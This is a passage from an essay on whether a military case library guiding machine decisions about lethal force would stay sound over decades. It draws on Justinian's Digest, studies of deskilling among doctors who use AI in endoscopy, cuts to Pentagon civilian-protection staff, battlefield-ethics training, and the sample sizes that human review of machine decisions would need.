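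## Would a case library stay sound if people stopped making the decisions?

Suppose the army in the thirty-year thought experiment has left its decisions about lethal force to machines that consult its case library. The text of the old cases is the same, but weapons, the meanings of words and people's opinions have changed. Nobody has removed the original mistakes, and the machines may have added thousands of entries of their own.

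### How a good library goes bad

Most checkpoint cases assume that somebody is driving. When a driverless delivery van approaches the barrier, someone has to decide whether a van that cannot hear a warning counts as having ignored it. A change of setting, such as from counterterrorism to a large war, is harder to notice. After counterterrorism strikes, investigators commonly assess the harm one incident at a time. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that collects lessons about harm to civilians, commissioned a study of how to assess that harm in a large war. According to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), commanders in such a war may need broad estimates instead. A library of single strikes could mislead a commander who orders hundreds a day, because the officers in the old cases probably had more time to check.

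Norms change too. In February 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying Wilhelm List and other German generals, ruled that an occupying army may sometimes shoot hostages as a last resort. The Fourth Geneva Convention of August 1949 forbade taking hostages at all. A case library that took no new cases after 1948 would still contain the permission and the tribunal's careful reasons for it.

Adding a treaty to a library is easy, but keeping up with norms that change without a document is harder. No authority announced when officers stopped losing their posts over a slap, for example. The terms used in records can also change. The Pentagon's current policy covers "civilian harm", which includes damage to civilian property as well as deaths and injuries. An older file that reports no civilian casualties may describe a strike that flattened an empty street, and a user who equates casualties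 with harm will think the strike did no civilian harm.

Every large library also starts with some bad verdicts. Getting rid of the moment-of-threat rule in *Barnes* required the dead man's mother, her lawyers, a judge willing to criticise the rule he was applying, and a court with the power to reject it. If nobody challenges or overturns verdicts in the army's library, a program can still report contradictions between entries, but a bad verdict that is consistent with similar cases will stay.

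Machine-made precedents can make such a mistake look well supported. Suppose people left two rulings on a certain kind of car, one right and one wrong. Each time another such car arrives, a program copies the verdict of a randomly chosen stored ruling and saves it as a new precedent. This process is called a Pólya urn. After 98 more cars the library has 100 rulings, and every number of wrong ones from 1 to 99 is equally likely. There is about a one-in-five chance that at least 90 of the 100 agree. A user would then see overwhelming agreement, even though people made only two of the rulings and the majority verdict is as likely to be wrong as right.

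Real programs do not choose at random, but any program that treats its own verdicts as new evidence runs a similar risk. If 98 people who were each right nine times in ten had judged those cars independently, about 88 of their verdicts would have been right. The library's makers could prevent the copying by labeling the machine's entries and stopping the program from citing them, but the newest usable precedent would then be thirty years old.

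### Justinian's Digest

Defenders of the storage view can point to the Digest, a library that survived much longer neglect. When the emperor Justinian issued it in 533, most of the Roman jurists it excerpts had been dead for about three hundred years. Many of its roughly 9,000 excerpts are opinions on particular cases, some of which concern killing.

In one case in the Digest, a man pruning a tree throws down a branch and kills a slave walking past. The jurist Paul says the pruner is liable if the branch fell in a public place and he did not shout in time for the man to avoid it. He adds that an older jurist, Mucius, had extended liability to private land, because a careful person would have foreseen the danger. A reader who has never pruned a tree can follow this reasoning, and might think of it outside a cellar in a French village. The Digest also contains the maxim that force may be repelled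 by force, which casuists were still using a thousand years later.

Lawyers in western Europe hardly used the Digest after about 600. Pope Gregory the Great cited it in 603, and the next firm evidence of its use is a Tuscan court record from 1076. A sixth-century manuscript survived in Italy, and most later copies seem to descend from it. In the early twelfth century a teacher called Irnerius began lecturing on the text at Bologna. He and his successors are called the glossators because they wrote glosses, or notes, between the lines and in the margins.

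The glossators had the verdicts and many of the reasons, but no living teacher of classical Roman law. They still learned to argue from the cases, and students came from all over Europe to study with them. This is strong evidence that a written collection can preserve a good deal of legal skill.

The glossators also had to explain words that had dropped out of use, and most of them needed Burgundio of Pisa to translate the Greek passages. They found many apparent contradictions in the Digest, which Justinian had claimed contained no real ones, so they collected the conflicting passages and worked out distinctions to reconcile them. The jurists excerpted in the Digest had often discussed which kind of lawsuit fitted the facts, but under a procedure that had disappeared before Justinian's time. Justinian had also ordered his compilers to alter the excerpts where necessary, and readers at Bologna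 usually could not tell where they had done so.

The glossators and their successors also had to judge which facts of a case were relevant. In the pruner's case, the slave's owner sued for the value of his property. Anyone who wanted to apply the case to the death of a free man had to decide whether the owner's financial loss was essential to it. Later lawyers in parts of Europe let widows and children sue, which the Roman jurists had not allowed.

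Justinian, perhaps the most powerful supporter of the storage view, forbade commentaries on the Digest. But by about 1240 the Bologna teacher Accursius had assembled nearly 97,000 notes on Justinian's law books. Courts came to rely so heavily on these notes, known as the gloss, that lawyers used to say the court does not recognise anything the gloss does not recognise.

The Digest is therefore good evidence that a library can keep its value after people stop using it. But it is a poor test of what happens when people stop judging, because Italian courts decided cases throughout those centuries. Jurists at Pavia were already writing commentaries on Lombard law in the eleventh century, so the glossators came to the Digest from a society that had never stopped settling disputes. Also, nobody in western Europe had relied on the Digest in the meantime, whereas the army's machines would rely on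 their library every night.

### Does skill fade when a machine helps?

An army that wanted to reopen its case library would need glossators, people with enough judgment to see what the old cases leave out. Vallor's argument about moral deskilling suggests such people might be hard to find. Nobody seems to have measured how fast moral skill fades, but researchers have studied whether doctors lose a simpler skill, finding growths in the bowel.

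*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors, who examine the bowel with a camera, began using software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4 percent in 648 examinations done without the software. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

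A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

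| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on the software may make doctors less watchful while they use it, and the effect may wear off after they stop.

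This is mildly reassuring about veterans, but less so about recruits. The inexperienced doctors did better with the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign that the doctors had learned anything lasting from it. A recruit who always has a program to find precedents might likewise review shootings well without learning to do it unaided.

Neither study tested anything close to thirty years without practice, because the doctors kept examining patients throughout. A pathologist can also check whether a growth is an adenoma, so a hospital can notice when its doctors start missing adenomas. The army would have no comparable way to notice if a review board began to miss relevant precedents.

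### When the staff leave and the files stay

A library also needs people to find out what happened in new cases, and an institution can lose them quickly. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to run, opened in 2023 after years of civilian deaths in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. It had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it still had nine in July 2026.

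Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expected commanders to favour cuts to the wider program before he polled them in early 2025, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). He offered them three options, the mildest of which cut 65 percent of the staff. Nine commanders chose that one, and two rejected all three and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that losing them would make mistaken targeting more likely, but it lost all of them.

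The center's files fared better than its staff. During the same year, the center gathered the military's guidance and training material on civilian harm into an online library for staff with the right clearance. It also gave its collected knowledge to an AI assistant. The Department of War said that in one exercise the assistant helped officers check information about civilians in 97 percent less time, but the department did not publish a figure for accuracy.

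The military also needed a common record of incidents, but work on it stopped. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the Army ended funding for a data platform for this purpose that had been on schedule to open on 1 October 2025. The center needed the platform for three of its nine purposes under the law. In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, and The Intercept (2026) points out that such a database could have helped.

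The cuts were not the program's only problem. It had struggled to hire qualified people, and its steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024. No one has established that the cuts caused particular deaths. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, report that the cuts could be connected to the strike, but Central Command was still investigating at the end of August. By then officials had drawn up a plan to increase the number of specialists across the military from about two dozen to about 70, less than half the original total, but Hegseth had not yet approved it.

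As defenders of the storage view can point out, this was a political choice, and a state could keep paying its investigators after machines had taken over the decisions. American commanders also never stopped making decisions, so the episode is better evidence about record-keeping than about moral skill. But it counts against the idea that a library is cheap to maintain once built. Guidance written in 2025 will stay online for years, even if no one is still recording the strikes that would show it to be out of date.

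### Practice on invented cases

An army could have people judge cases for practice, as a middle course between handing every decision to machines and keeping people in all of them. The most relevant evidence comes from Iraq, where in late 2007 an American general, worried by surveys of how soldiers treated civilians, ordered ethics training for his whole division. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

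The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short clips from war films, including one from *Black Hawk Down* in which it is unclear whether a child is a fighter, and then discussed them with their own leaders. Each commander taught the leaders directly below him, who taught those below them, until the training reached small groups who fought together. The leaders had a script of questions and could connect the clips to problems their unit was facing.

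Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers three to four months after it.

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
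| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

All these changes except the one in hitting and kicking are larger than chance would be likely to produce. But there was no untrained comparison group, so something else that changed during those months may have caused them. The soldiers also reported their own behaviour after their commanders had told them what was expected, and they decided for themselves what counted as "unnecessarily". Warner and colleagues reply that an improvement over time is striking because, in the wider army survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse. They credit the leaders' discussions more than the particular clips.

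The strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had seen, and the soldiers who had seen the most treated civilians worst. This is a problem for a simple version of the practice view. Experience seems to need discussion and correction before it improves judgment, and a case library could supply material for both.

The training used invented cases, but the soldiers who discussed them were on patrol the same week. The study therefore supports using invented cases alongside real decisions, but provides little evidence on whether they could replace them. Other collections also depend on discussion. The 52 scenarios in the Centre for Military Ethics' *Education and training* come on playing cards for small groups to discuss. *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel* proposes discussing annotated case reports during medical simulations, but the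 idea is untested.

*Battlefield ethics training* argues for putting moral decisions into demanding field exercises, where soldiers practise with the people they will deploy with and can try again after a mistake. It warns that the method won't solve everything, and that greater moral awareness may at first leave some soldiers more vulnerable. Exercises also have to include believable civilians. The center's staff watched large Army exercises and found realistic civilians missing almost everywhere, so an officer could finish one without having to think about anyone like the baker.

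Simulated decisions can probably train part of the judgment that a library needs. An instructor can present a rare case twenty times in a week, and can include uneventful cases, such as silent cellars and harmless cars, that real investigators never write up. Airline pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, which are reliable because engineers know how an aircraft behaves when an engine stops. A checkpoint simulator can show whether the driver had a bomb, but its designer can only offer an opinion on whether the soldier was justified in firing, given what he could see. If people stopped making real decisions, then after thirty years the designers themselves might have learned about lethal force only from simulators.

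### Judging a sample of real decisions

It would be better if people regularly judged some of the machines' real decisions. The program could refer cases to them when its precedents leave the answer open, as Canavotto and Horty's approach allows. But it would not have referred the case of the driver fleeing gunfire, which looked settled, so people also need to review a random sample of the cases that look settled.

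The sample would have to be large. Suppose the machines decide 10,000 times a year whether to fire, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. A board that judges 200 randomly chosen decisions will see two wrong ones on average, but has about a 13 percent chance of seeing none. If only ten decisions are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 82 percent, and the board would have to judge roughly 2,600 cases to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The board would therefore also need complaints from families and reports from patrols.

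Reviewers should reach their own verdicts before they see the machine's, since even an arbitrary example of a prison sentence influenced the judges in the war-crimes experiment. They should also be able to question witnesses and visit the site. If they saw only the machine's records, they would be relying on its designers' view of which facts matter.

With those conditions, this arrangement would do more than simulation to keep a library sound. Reviewers would encounter new weapons and customs through real cases, and their verdicts would add precedents that no machine had copied. It would also keep some practitioners in work, though far fewer than an army has now, and they would judge with more time and less fear than a soldier at a checkpoint.

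The reviewers would need the power to change the library and stop the machines from following a bad precedent. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until the Pentagon pushed him out, told Turse that the remaining staff were still trying to do good work but that most of it had no effect on operations.
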